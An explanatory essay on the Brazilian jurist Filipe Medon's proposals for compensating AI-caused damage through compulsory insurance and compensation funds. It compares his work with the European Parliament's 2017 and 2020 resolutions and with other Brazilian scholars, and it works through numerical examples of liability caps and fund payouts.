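# Filipe Medon on insurance, compensation funds and joint liability for damage caused by AI

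## Medon's case for spreading the losses

Filipe Medon is a Brazilian civil law scholar who writes about civil liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. He argues that society should share the losses from AI so that the injured person does not bear them alone. Two of the means he discusses are compulsory insurance, which the law requires before an activity may go ahead, and compensation funds, which are funded by levies or taxes and pay victims whom liability and insurance do not cover. Much of the Brazilian debate on these ideas responds to two European Parliament resolutions, from 2017 and 2020.

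Medon first made the case in a master's dissertation at Rio de Janeiro State University (UERJ), which the examiners approved on 5 December 2019. Anderson Schreiber, a professor of civil law there, supervised it, and the university catalogued it under Medon's last surname, Affonso. Affonso (2019), in *Inteligência Artificial e danos*, looked at accidents with self-driving cars and discrimination by biased algorithms, and then at remedies outside liability law. Medon (2020), in the book *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil*, kept the dissertation's three chapters with nearly the same headings and added an analysis of the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2022 he sat on the commission of jurists that the Federal Senate set up to help draft an AI bill. Tepedino, Medon and two colleagues (2025), in *L’I.A et la responsabilité civile*, Brazil's national report for a conference in South Korea,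 described how Brazilian law deals with AI damage.

### Fault, risk and the unpaid victim

When Tepedino and colleagues wrote, Brazil had no statute on liability for AI, so the general rules applied. Under the fault-based rule ("responsabilidade subjetiva") in Article 186 of the Civil Code of 2002, a person who violates another's right and causes harm, whether intentionally or through negligence or imprudence, commits an unlawful act. Article 927 requires that person to compensate for the harm. The victim must prove intent, negligence or imprudence.

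The sole paragraph of Article 927 drops the fault requirement where a statute says so, or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature puts the rights of others at risk. Under this strict liability ("responsabilidade objetiva"), the victim must still prove harm and its cause, but not fault.

The older of the two rules is fault, the basis of the Civil Code of 1916. Lawyers then understood fault as a moral failing, and victims found it very hard to prove. After the Constitution of 1988, legislators increasingly tied compensation to the risk of an activity, which left Brazil with a dual system. The Consumer Protection Code adds liability for defective products and services. According to Tepedino and colleagues, it already covered software, whereas the European Union had to rewrite its product liability directive to do so. Bill 4 of 2025 would amend the current Civil Code, and Baptista's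 *Brazilian Civil Code Reform*, a law firm's guide, describes liability in the digital environment as one of the parts of the reform most relevant to companies.

An example from the conference questionnaire shows the obstacles a victim can face. An AI system that manages the water on a large farm misreads its soil-moisture sensors, floods several fields and destroys the crops. Suppose the farmer sues under Article 186. A developer who designed and tested the system with care may have committed no fault, because machine learning allows a system to reach results that its developers did not foresee. The system is also opaque, so the farmer cannot see why it misread the data. The farmer must also choose a defendant. The questionnaire lists developers, manufacturers, operators, owners and data suppliers, whose roles overlap, and each has a reason to blame another.

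Salles and Costa (2023), two civil lawyers who draw on Medon's book, argue in *A securitização dos danos causados por inteligência artificial* that strict liability removes the first of these obstacles but leaves much of the rest. They think the sole paragraph of Article 927 can in principle cover AI, since it contains no closed list of dangerous activities. But a court would still have to judge how dangerous the particular system is, establish the causal link and identify who must pay. They suggest that judges might presume causation where it is probable and the victim lacks the expertise to prove it. Even a victim who wins may wait years for the judgment and then find that the defendant cannot pay.

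Tepedino and colleagues are less concerned and see no difficulty for now in applying the traditional rules to AI. They disagree with Salles and Costa less than it seems, because they were asking which rule governs a case, while Salles and Costa were asking whether compensation is actually paid.

### Two meanings of solidarity

The Portuguese word "solidariedade" has two legal meanings that are easy to confuse. In constitutional law, it means social solidarity, the principle that members of society share burdens. In the law of obligations, "responsabilidade solidária" is joint liability, which lets the victim claim the whole sum from any one of several liable parties. The party that pays then has a right of recourse to recover the others' shares from them.

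Joint liability and spreading losses across society can each exist without the other. A fund that pays victims out of general taxation spreads losses across society but makes nobody jointly liable. Two business partners who both sign for a loan may be jointly liable for it, without any of the loss being spread across society.

The constitutional principle entered liability law mainly as an argument for strict liability. The Affonso dissertation quotes a 2006 article by Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, a civil lawyer who taught at UERJ. She says that liability once depended on finding a culprit, whereas strict liability moves the cost from the victim to whoever created the occasion for the harm, who can pass it on to the community, for instance through higher prices. Salles and Costa make the same point in terms of competing rights, arguing that the victim's claim to reparation outweighs the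 defendant's freedom to answer only for proven fault.

If several companies helped cause the flooding of the farmer's fields and one of them is bankrupt, joint liability lets the farmer claim the full amount from any of the others, so the companies carry the risk of that bankruptcy. Insurance spreads the loss more widely, among everyone who pays a premium, and a fund spreads it among everyone who pays the levy or tax. Social solidarity is a reason for all of these devices, but it doesn't much help a legislator decide which to adopt or how much each contributor should pay.

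Medon calls his premise "solidarização", which could suggest either social solidarity or joint liability. In the dissertation he uses it in the first sense, to mean dividing technological risk among the various actors in society in order to protect people who have suffered unjust harm. The premise therefore does not commit him to joint liability in every case.

### The argument of the third chapter

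The third chapter of Medon's book, about 75 pages long, is titled "alternative and complementary solutions" to civil liability. The first part treats solidarity as a general guideline for liability in a society of risks (3.1), the second discusses granting legal personality to AI systems (3.2), and the third covers compulsory insurance and compensation funds (3.3). The dissertation has the same three parts, and its introduction explains the reasoning.

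Medon begins with the existing rules, which he finds adequate overall, provided that scholars and courts work to adapt them to the new harms. He doubts that one regime could suit every kind of AI, because a robot nanny, a toy, a factory machine and a chatbot differ in function and autonomy. For both of the harms he studies, the main rule generally comes from the Consumer Protection Code, supplemented by fault-based and strict liability. For self-driving cars, the choice of regime depends partly on whether the people involved expose one another to comparable risks.

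Medon examines proposals "de lege ferenda", about what the law should become, because other writers argue that the traditional rules cannot keep up with increasingly autonomous machines. He credits Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor who sat on his examining panel, with the idea of insurance and funds as alternatives to liability. She had presented them in 2019 as ways to compensate victims fully for decisions that an AI system makes on its own.

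Medon's case rests on two premises. The first is social solidarity, which he treats as binding on private parties as well as on the state, because the norms of the 1988 Constitution apply directly to private relations. Those norms can therefore guide the sharing of risk where legislators drafting ordinary statutes never imagined the problem. The second is that a robot, however autonomous, always serves some human interest, and whoever holds that interest should bear the risk to a greater or lesser degree. The aim is full reparation, the principle that compensation should match the whole harm. Medon calls this the chief command of present-day liability law.

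Medon can use these premises to test each proposal by asking whether the victim gets paid and whether the people who benefit bear the cost. Legal personality for AI does badly on this test, for reasons set out below. He calls insurance promising in the book's conclusion (p. 410, quoted by Salles and Costa), but leaves open who should buy it and who should finance a compensation fund.

The argument is somewhat strained, because if the existing rules are adequate, it is unclear why victims would need anything more. The best answer is probably that insurance and funds are "complementary" to those rules. Rules can settle who owes compensation and still leave the victim with a debtor whom nobody can identify or who has no money, and insurance or a fund can then compensate the victim. The premise about human interests also has a gap. A self-driving taxi serves its passenger, its fleet owner and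 its manufacturer at once, so the premise implies that the robot should not ultimately pay, but not which of the parties it serves should.

Medon had to rely on foreign writing for these proposals because so little had been written in Brazil. He warns that he is not doing comparative law, which would require a much closer study of how each device works in its home country. Without that study, he says, transplanting them to Brazil would be uncritical.

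### Should the robot owe the money?

Electronic personality is a proposed legal status under which an AI system would own assets and owe compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of applying it to the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Its practical appeal is that a victim could claim compensation from the robot without having to find out which of several companies made the mistake.

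Medon thinks robots are best classified today as things. Salles and Costa, who report this from the 2020 book, explain that robots fit neither Article 2 of the Civil Code, which deals with human beings, nor Articles 41 to 44, which deal with legal persons such as companies and public bodies. This argument describes only the present law, which a legislature could amend, so Medon also asks who would manage a robot's assets, how anyone could punish it, and whether personality is the only way of securing compensation, or even the least burdensome one. In the dissertation he also adopts a caution from the American scholar Jack Balkin that when we deal with a robot we are dealing with the people who deploy it, even if we fail to notice them.

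The doubts about assets seem the most serious. A robot has no income of its own unless the law provides for one, and a new robot has no money, so someone such as the manufacturer or owner must supply it. That money then compensates the victim, and the robot's legal personality is a means of holding it.

Defenders can answer that the law already does this with companies, which own property, sign contracts and pay damages without being conscious. Medon's dissertation quotes the philosopher Mathias Risse making this comparison. A legislature could in principle require a minimum endowment for each robot as a condition of use, and the victim would then face one known debtor with known funds. That would be a real gain for someone in the farmer's position, and Medon's point that robots are things under the current Code does not refute this.

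The reply does not establish that the victim needs the robot to be a person. Souza (2020), another UERJ civil lawyer, criticises personality for animals and AI in *Dilemas atuais do conceito jurídico de personalidade*, arguing that personality is justified only where it is necessary for a legally relevant purpose and has at least some basis in social reality. In Souza's view, the proposals for AI are attempts to solve a problem of civil liability. A compulsory insurance policy attached to the robot could give the victim the same known source of money while the robot remained a thing, so Medon's question about the least burdensome mechanism matters here.

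Legal personality for robots could also leave victims worse off. Marco Aurélio de Castro Júnior, who defended it in a 2009 doctoral thesis, saw it as an advantage that nobody would have to pursue the robot's programmers, manufacturers or sellers. But if the robot's endowment were too small to cover the harm, this would shield the people who had the money to compensate the victim. Judging by these texts, Medon has the stronger argument, at least as long as someone other than the robot has to supply the funds.

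### The hearing of 13 May 2022

The Senate's commission had to draft a single text to replace three AI bills then before Congress. On 13 May 2022 it held a public hearing on civil liability, which Medon moderated by video link with Danilo Doneda, a fellow member. The official transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), includes Medon's full opening statement, which is less than a page long.

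Medon told the commission that full reparation of victims should be its "north", and that the Constitution requires this focus. He called scientific, technological and economic development necessary and healthy, and said the commission had to reconcile it with reparation, but he put reparation first. He warned against tempting, easy answers. He also asked whether Brazil needed to legislate on AI liability at all, and reminded his colleagues that there are many kinds of AI, whose different risks call for different legal solutions.

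He did not answer his own question or mention insurance or funds. He was giving a moderator's introduction, so these omissions are weak evidence of his views. The question is consistent with his dissertation, in which he had found the existing rules adequate. Schreiber, his former supervisor, spoke next and said that the general rules could in principle be sufficient.

The commission's report became the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025), a guide for legal practitioners. Tepedino and colleagues read the approved text as leaving the existing liability regimes in place. They found the main change in Article 37, which requires a judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or when the workings of the AI system make proof excessively difficult. That would help a farmer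 who cannot find out why the irrigation system failed, but not if the defendant has no money to pay compensation.

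## What the European Parliament proposed in 2017 and 2020

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can ask the European Commission to propose a law, and the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Both resolutions that Brazilian scholars discuss were such requests, so neither was binding.

### The options of 2017

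The European Parliament passed *Civil law rules on robotics* on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. In it, Parliament requested a directive on the legal questions that robots and AI were likely to raise over the next 10 to 15 years.

The European Parliament (2017, paragraph 53) asked the Commission to evaluate whether liability should be strict or based on "risk management". Under risk management, liability falls on the person who was able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences, rather than the one who acted negligently.

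Strict liability and risk management seem to address different questions, since the first determines what the victim must prove and the second determines who should pay. Rosenvald (2022), a Brazilian public prosecutor and civil law scholar, argues in *O seguro e as tecnologias digitais emergentes* that the law needs both, and points out that a duty to prevent harm does not remove the duty to compensate for it.

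Parliament was more definite about insurance. In paragraph 57 it described a compulsory scheme, like the one for cars, as a possible solution to the difficulty of allocating responsibility. But motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. In paragraph 58 Parliament added that a fund could pay for uninsured damage.

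Paragraph 59 lists solutions for the Commission to study. Producers or owners of certain categories of robot might have to insure them. A compensation fund might do more than pay for uninsured damage. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund, or jointly took out insurance, might get limited liability in return. The fund could cover all robots, or each category could have its own. Contributors could pay a single fee when a robot went on the market or periodic levies during its lifetime. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage. The final option, for the long run, is electronic personality.

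In the annex, which set out what the law should contain, Parliament recommended compulsory insurance, possibly bought by the producer, and a supplementary fund. It did not recommend electronic personality there.

Limited liability is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, where Parliament said that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. One could reply that liability would be limited because of a contribution to the fund, not because a robot caused the harm. But the victim would still not be fully compensated unless the fund paid whatever the contributor no longer owed, and Parliament did not expressly require that.

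### The operator in the 2020 draft

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is much more specific, because it contains a complete draft regulation. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament asked for a regulation because regulations apply directly in every member state.

Parliament saw no need to rewrite liability law as a whole. The 1985 product liability directive would continue to cover producers once the EU had updated it, and national fault-based law would cover most hackers and other outsiders who interfere with a system. The new rules were for operators. Parliament compared an operator to a car owner, who controls a risk and is often the first person the victim can identify.

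The draft distinguishes two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support, which also gives it some control over the risk. A bus company that runs a driverless shuttle is the frontend operator, and a software firm that keeps supplying the shuttle with data and updates is probably a backend operator. If the software firm also counts as the producer, the product liability directive applies to it instead of the draft's rules.

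Only an "affected person" can claim under the regulation, meaning someone who suffers harm and is not the system's operator. In the earlier example of the flooded farm, the farmer controls the irrigation system and benefits from it, so the farmer would probably be its frontend operator and could not claim, although a neighbour whose land was flooded could. The farmer would have to rely on the contract with the supplier or on product liability.

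For high-risk systems, the operator would be strictly liable. The draft defines high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what one can reasonably expect. An annex would list every such system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. An operator could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously. It could rely on force majeure, and the victim's own contribution to the harm could reduce or remove the operator's liability. Both kinds of operator would need enough insurance to cover the compensation the regulation required.

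All other systems would stay under fault-based liability, but the law would presume that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by proving either that someone had activated the system without the operator's knowledge despite all reasonable precautions, or that the operator had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed the available updates. If a hacker caused the harm and either the victim could not trace the hacker or the hacker had no money, the operator would have to pay.

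Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022), in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, praise the draft for its clear structure but object that victims of lower-risk systems would still depend on fault. The presumption of fault resolves much of this objection, since the operator, not the victim, would have to produce the evidence. But a careful operator would still owe nothing, and the victim would bear the loss.

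The draft regulation would cover Medon's second type of harm, discrimination by biased algorithms, less well than car accidents. It would cover significant immaterial harm only if that harm led to a verifiable economic loss. A person who was humiliated by a biased system but suffered no financial loss would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, which the draft leaves in place.

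### Three victims and one ceiling

The draft caps what the operator of a high-risk system has to pay at €2 million for death or for harm to health or physical integrity, and at €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm. If one operation of a system injures several people and their combined compensation exceeds the cap, each person's payment is reduced proportionally so that the total equals the cap.

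Suppose that the driverless shuttle is on the high-risk list and injures three pedestrians in one accident. Their recoverable losses come to €3 million, so each receives two thirds of the claim:

| Victim | Loss | Payment | Unpaid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | €1,500,000 | €1,000,000 | €500,000 |
| Bruno | €1,000,000 | €666,667 | €333,333 |
| Clara | €500,000 | €333,333 | €166,667 |
| Total | €3,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

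Each of them would have received full compensation if the shuttle had injured nobody else. If ten victims had each lost €1 million, the payment would fall to €200,000 per person.

Joint liability still leaves the €1 million above the ceiling unpaid, and the operators' compulsory insurance would not have to cover it. Ana, Bruno and Clara could claim the whole €2 million from either the bus company or the software firm. Suppose the bus company pays and the software firm had 60% of the control over the risk. The bus company can then recover €1.2 million from the software firm, but only after the victims have received everything the regulation entitles them to. If the software firm is bankrupt, the bus company bears the full €2 million.

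The victims might recover the rest through a product liability claim if a defect in the shuttle caused the accident, or through claims under contract and consumer law, which the draft also preserves. But pedestrians usually have no contract with a bus company, and strict liability for operators was meant to spare them difficulties like proving a defect.

Parliament justified the low ceiling by saying that the regulation concerns harm to a single person from a single operation, while a defective product line can injure many people. That might justify a ceiling for each victim, but not one shared by everyone injured in the same accident. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto single out this case in their criticism of the ceilings. The draft's preamble also mentions a right to "full compensation", which the three pedestrians would not get.

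For systems that are not high-risk, the draft leaves the amount of compensation to national law. The same three people could therefore claim the full €3 million if the shuttle were not on the high-risk list, the operator could not disprove fault, and national law set no ceiling. Victims of high-risk systems would win more easily than victims of other systems, but might receive less. A legislator could defend this as necessary to make strict liability insurable, but it conflicts with Medon's aim of full reparation.

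### What changed on funds and personality

In 2017 Parliament proposed the compensation fund as a regular part of the scheme. The fund would pay whenever insurance was missing, and Parliament expected contributions linked to robots to finance it. In paragraph 25 of its 2020 resolution, Parliament said that an EU-level compensation mechanism "funded with public money" was not the right way to fill gaps in insurance. It preferred to have the Commission work with insurers on suitable policies.

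The fund Parliament rejected in 2020 would have been financed by general taxation, unlike its 2017 options, which involved fees and periodic contributions. In recital 22 of the 2020 draft, Parliament still encouraged member states to set up special funds for a limited period in exceptional cases. One example is an event that harms many people and leads to compensation significantly above the ceilings. Another is harm from a system that is not yet on the high-risk list and so has no insurance.

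Ana, Bruno and Clara might therefore receive the missing €1 million from a national fund, but they could not count on it. A recital explains a law without imposing a duty, and the draft does not define "significantly" or say who would finance the fund. The articles of the 2020 draft also omit the permanent fund proposed in 2017, with its choice of levies and its link to a register, which is a substantial retreat for someone who wants to spread losses across society.

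Parliament changed its position on electronic personality more clearly. It now said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The law could instead hold liable the people in the value chain who create, maintain or control the risk. Medon had objected to personality on similar grounds, but neither necessarily influenced the other.

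Parliament also changed its position on who should buy the insurance. The 2017 annex suggested requiring producers to buy it, while the 2020 draft puts the duty on operators, although recital 22 calls for an investigation into linking insurance to the product instead of the responsible person.

### Which resolution Medon used

Medon's dissertation could have drawn only on the 2017 resolution, because his examiners approved it more than ten months before Parliament's vote in October 2020. In the introduction, Affonso quotes the 2017 text on ethics, including the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. He also quotes a resolution of 12 February 2019 on industrial policy for AI and robotics, in which Parliament warned that malicious or negligent use of AI could threaten security, democracy and fundamental rights.

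The remedies in Medon's third chapter (robot personality, compulsory insurance and compensation funds) all appear in paragraph 59 of the 2017 resolution, so the resolution is a plausible source for the chapter, alongside Mulholland's work.

The imprint of Medon's book gives only the year 2020, so the book may have come out before or after the resolution of 20 October. He had already taken up insurance and funds in his dissertation, before the resolution existed. Without a passage in which he discusses the resolution, there are no grounds for saying that it influenced him or that he accepted its ceilings.

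Other Brazilian scholars took up the European texts, and their views are easy to mistake for Medon's. In one article, Rosenvald bases his own argument for insurance and funds on paragraphs 57 to 59 of the 2017 resolution. He cites Medon's book once, at page 359, in the part on legal personality, and only for the point that the autonomy of AI is purely technological and far removed from human ethical action.

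### What became law

As Rosenvald notes, Parliament again called on 3 May 2022 for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with presumed fault for other systems. The European Commission's *Relatório do resumo da avaliação de impacto* (2022) accompanied its more cautious proposal for a directive adapting the rules on non-contractual liability to AI. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove and left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

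Parliament's request to update product liability came closest to success. The EU replaced the 1985 directive with Directive 2024/2853, under which manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, including software. The new directive neither requires manufacturers to buy insurance nor creates the separate regime for operators that Parliament wanted. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

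## Can insurance and a fund pay for AI damage?

Medon devotes about 25 pages of his book to compulsory insurance and compensation funds. He calls insurance promising in his conclusion, in the passage that Salles and Costa quote, and points to the precedent of motor vehicle insurance and to writers who have argued for decades for insuring the risks of technological progress. He wants public policy to decide who buys the insurance and who finances the funds, with civil society taking part.

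He had said much the same in 2019. The Affonso dissertation calls compulsory insurance "a very promising path", especially given the experience of some European countries. It adds that in Brazil, writers on car accidents have defended the idea since the 1970s. But Medon warns there that people who rely on insurance might take less care, which could lead to more accidents.

Filipe Albuquerque Matos, a Portuguese author with a similar name, reaches more definite conclusions than Medon does. In *Sociedade de Informação, Responsabilidade Civil e Seguros*, Matos (2021) calls compulsory insurance and a compulsory register of robots necessary, and says a guarantee fund is worth considering.

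### Two fuller designs

Rosenvald would require insurance only for technologies that pose a considerable risk to others, and only where those responsible probably could not compensate victims from their own assets or voluntary insurance. He would cap liability at a fixed sum to make insurers willing to offer cover. Where the risks resemble those of road traffic, victims could claim directly from the insurer.

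A small surcharge would finance his fund, which would pay when a system has no insurance, when nobody can identify it, and when the loss exceeds the insured sum. Rosenvald does not think insurance can replace liability rules altogether. He made a similar point at the hearing of 13 May 2022, where he listed compulsory insurance and collective funds alongside civil liability, public policy and administrative penalties, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

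Following the Spanish author José Antonio Badillo Arias, Salles and Costa would require insurance for robots that learn, interact with people and make decisions with a high degree of autonomy. Small entertainment robots would need little or no cover. The manufacturer would buy the policy. A compulsory register would record each robot's manufacturer, owner, technical features and inspections.

They also discuss enforcement. Owners or users without insurance would face severe penalties, and the authorities could temporarily deactivate a robot whose policy had expired. The most advanced robots might carry a black box that records their operations. Salles and Costa want a fund to supplement the insurance but, like the European Parliament in 2017, they don't specify how it would be structured or when contributions would be made.

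Making the insurance compulsory would also help victims in court. When liability insurance is voluntary, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice does not let a victim sue the insurer without also suing the policyholder. When the law required the insurance, Article 788 of the Civil Code made the insurer pay the victim directly. Congress has since replaced the Code's insurance chapter with Law 15.040 of 2024, so it would be safer for a statute on AI insurance to state expressly that victims can claim directly from the insurer.

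### A fire that costs R$10 million

Suppose an autonomous delivery robot crashes into a warehouse and starts a fire, causing R$10 million in damage. The robot's insurance policy covers up to R$6 million. A fund pays the rest, up to R$5 million per accident. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Insurer pays | Fund pays | Still unpaid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insured robot, no fund | R$6 million | R$0 | R$4 million |
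| Insured robot, with a fund | R$6 million | R$4 million | R$0 |
| Uninsured robot, with a fund | R$0 | R$5 million | R$5 million |
| Unidentified robot, with a fund | R$0 | R$5 million | R$5 million |

The warehouse owner receives R$5 million from the fund whether the robot is uninsured or unidentified. If the robot is uninsured, the owner can sue the responsible company for the other R$5 million, and the fund can try to recover what it paid. If the fire has destroyed the robot's registration number and nobody knows whose robot it was, there is no one to sue, and the owner bears the remaining R$5 million.

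The fund also needs enough income. If 20,000 registered robots each pay R$500 a year, it collects R$10 million, enough for two fires a year involving uninsured robots. If a faulty software update caused 100 insured robots to start such fires on the same day, the insurers would owe R$600 million and the fund R$400 million, or 40 years of contributions.

A weak point in the comparison with cars is that thousands of robots may run the same software and fail together. Human drivers mostly crash independently of one another, so an insurer can use all drivers' premiums to pay for the accidents of a few. Rosenvald accepts that insurers cannot fully cover catastrophic losses and suggests a partnership between the state and private companies to cover them.

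### Setting a price without accident data

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often accidents will happen and how much they will cost. If one robot in a thousand caused a loss of R$100,000 each year, the expected cost would be R$100 per robot per year, before expenses and profit. For a new kind of AI system, the insurer knows neither number, and a system update could change both.

Rosenvald warns that insurers may therefore offer no cover at all. Compulsory insurance would then in effect ban the technology, since nobody could get the insurance required to use it. His ceiling on liability solves part of this problem because insurers would know the most they could lose on one claim, though they still wouldn't know how many claims to expect.

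Salles and Costa would reduce the uncertainty through clear liability rules and the register. Over time, insurers could use the register to see which models cause more accidents and charge more to cover them. This seems reasonable for robots sold in large numbers, but it cannot help insurers price the first policies.

Insurers abroad have begun to exclude AI risks and to sell cover for them. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before insuring it, which partly makes up for the missing accident history.

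Insurers can already price some AI risks. When insurance is voluntary, they can refuse to cover a system that does badly in testing, but a compulsory scheme needs a rule for such systems. The rule could keep these systems off the market, make insurers share the risk, or leave it to the compensation fund, which would then hold the worst risks.

### What Brazil's insurers asked for

CNseg, the confederation of Brazilian insurers, wrote to Medon's commission on 10 June 2022, four weeks after the hearing. In the letter, *Ofício PRESI-024/2022* (2022), it asked for fault-based liability, under which a company that had complied with the law would not have to pay. It also wanted regulation in proportion to risk, with industries largely writing their own rules under state supervision. The letter did not mention compulsory insurance or a fund for AI damage.

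The request for fault-based liability matters because a liability policy covers only what the insured party owes. If the warehouse owner must prove that the robot's manufacturer was negligent and cannot, neither the manufacturer nor its insurer owes anything. So compulsory insurance would protect the victim if the defendant went bankrupt, but it would not make fault easier to prove. Rosenvald and Salles and Costa avoid this problem by combining insurance with strict liability.

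CNseg presented its views on the AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies in 2025. Its slides, Carvalhal's *Projeto de Lei nº 2338/2023* (2025), propose nine changes, none of them about liability, compulsory insurance or a fund. This omission does not show that insurers oppose compulsory cover. Insurers use AI to assess risks, handle claims and detect fraud, so they have reasons to comment on the bill as possible defendants as well as sellers of insurance.

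Two of the changes CNseg wanted could make AI risks harder to price. The bill would require companies to report unexpected and significant risks discovered after a system is in use, while CNseg wanted reports only after serious or significant harm. CNseg also wanted the conclusions of algorithmic impact assessments to go only to the regulator. It argued that companies would otherwise have to report too much and might expose trade secrets. Those are real drawbacks, but AI accidents are still rare, so near misses are useful evidence about them.

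The slides also give a good reason to make insurance compulsory, although CNseg does not use them to argue for that. Only 17% of Brazil's cars and 8% of its cultivated land are insured, so a farmer whose AI irrigation system flooded the fields would probably have no crop insurance, and a driver who hit someone would probably have no voluntary policy.

### Limits on the policy and on the debt

Salles and Costa recognise that limits on payment appear to conflict with full reparation, which both the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code protect. They reply that those rules govern what the person who caused the harm owes, while an insurance policy is a contract whose parties can agree on a maximum. They want the fund to cover the rest.

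This works if the limit applies only to the policy. In the example, the insurer pays R$6 million, but the manufacturer still owes the remaining R$4 million. The victim can claim that sum from the manufacturer or receive it from the fund, which can then recover it from the manufacturer.

Rosenvald's ceiling threatens full reparation more because, like the European Parliament's, it limits the liability itself. If the ceiling were R$6 million, the warehouse owner would depend entirely on the fund for the other R$4 million, and the fund's contributors would bear that cost permanently.

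Rosenvald can answer that a guaranteed payment of R$6 million is worth more to the victim than a claim for R$10 million against a company with no money. That reply is strong when the company is small, but weak when the company could easily pay the full sum, because the ceiling then protects a solvent defendant at the expense of the victim or the fund. If full reparation comes first, as it does for Medon, limiting the policy is the better choice unless the fund is certain to make up the difference.

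### Would insurance make people careless?

In the dissertation, Medon worries that people take more risks when someone else pays for the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. Rosenvald shares this worry to some extent and says that insurance should affect each person's duty of care as little as possible.

Salles and Costa argue that a well-designed insurance policy can prevent harm. Under the Civil Code rules they describe, people lost their cover if they intentionally increased the risk or failed to limit the damage after an accident. Insurers can also monitor what they insure. Some car insurers already use sensors to warn drivers who are speeding, and an insurer of robots could carry out audits and technical inspections. Lower premiums for safer models would give manufacturers a reason to make their robots safer.

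Withdrawing liability cover can hurt the victim as well as the careless owner. If the insurer could refuse to pay because a delivery company deliberately disabled its robot's brakes, the warehouse owner might receive nothing. A better rule would make the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the company.

Premiums can discourage carelessness only if they vary with the risk. Salles and Costa welcome a 2021 circular from Brazil's insurance regulator, SUSEP, that gives insurers more freedom to tailor liability policies. But the circular also allows policies to cover fines and penalties, so a company could insure itself against part of its punishment, which gives Medon's warning more weight.

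Insurance seems more likely to help prevent damage when the manufacturer pays the premiums. The owner of a self-driving car can install updates and have the car serviced, but cannot redesign its software.

### Who bears the cost?

Rosenvald asks whether the owner or the manufacturer should buy the insurance but does not choose. Arias favours having the owner, lessee or holder of the robot buy it, as with cars. That person or the insurer could then recover the money from anyone else whose fault contributed to the harm. Salles and Costa prefer the manufacturer, because it profits most from the robots and can spread the cost by raising prices.

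Owners may end up paying much of the cost whether they or the manufacturers have to buy the insurance. If cover costs R$1,200 a year, an owner can pay an insurer directly or pay the manufacturer a higher price. The choice still affects enforcement. The authorities have fewer manufacturers than owners to check, but a foreign manufacturer may be beyond their reach, while the owner and the robot are usually in Brazil.

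The state could finance the compensation fund through general taxation. Salles and Costa quote the jurist Teresa Ancona Lopez, who says that risks are truly shared only when compulsory insurance is combined with state funds, or with funds that also take contributions from the companies that expose society to the most risk. They caution that any scheme must take account of Brazil's already high taxes.

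Medon starts from the premise that whoever a robot serves should bear its risks, which suggests that most of the money should come from manufacturers, owners and users. His other premise, social solidarity, would also allow a public contribution, particularly after a disaster too large for the levies to cover. He does not say how the funding should be divided.

The motor model is also harder to apply to harm that does not come from a physical machine. A biased hiring system might unfairly reject thousands of people, each with a small loss that is difficult to prove. Salles and Costa suggest that a fund could help compensate large groups and repair harm to collective rights. For discrimination, the other type of harm Medon studies, such a fund is probably more useful than thousands of separate insurance claims.

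### What happened to motor-accident insurance

In 1974, Brazil's Congress created DPVAT, a compulsory insurance scheme for road accidents. Salles and Costa mention it in a footnote as insurance that protects victims regardless of who was at fault. Vehicle owners paid a yearly premium, and victims had to prove only the accident and the resulting harm. A pool of insurers paid even when the vehicle was unidentified or its owner had not paid the premium. DPVAT already did for road accidents part of what Rosenvald wants an AI fund to do.

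DPVAT did not provide full reparation. It covered death, permanent disability and medical expenses, but not damage to property, so it would have paid nothing for the warehouse. The payment for a death was R$13,500, an amount Congress did not raise after 2007. Victims could sue the driver for the rest, and the courts deducted what DPVAT had already paid.

The government set the premium at zero from 2021, when the scheme had large reserves, and the state bank Caixa Econômica Federal took over the payments. The money ran out, and Caixa stopped accepting claims for accidents from 15 November 2023 onwards. In May 2024 Congress created a replacement, SPVAT, through Complementary Law 207, but it repealed the law that December, before owners had paid any premiums.

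In 2022, Rosenvald described compulsory motor insurance as a success, although he did not say whether he meant Brazil's scheme or those of other countries. DPVAT gives him some support, since it paid victims for more than four decades without making them prove fault. It failed because the government stopped collecting premiums while the scheme was still paying claims, and Congress then abandoned the replacement. The failure was not due to a new risk, as insurers had decades of data on road accidents.

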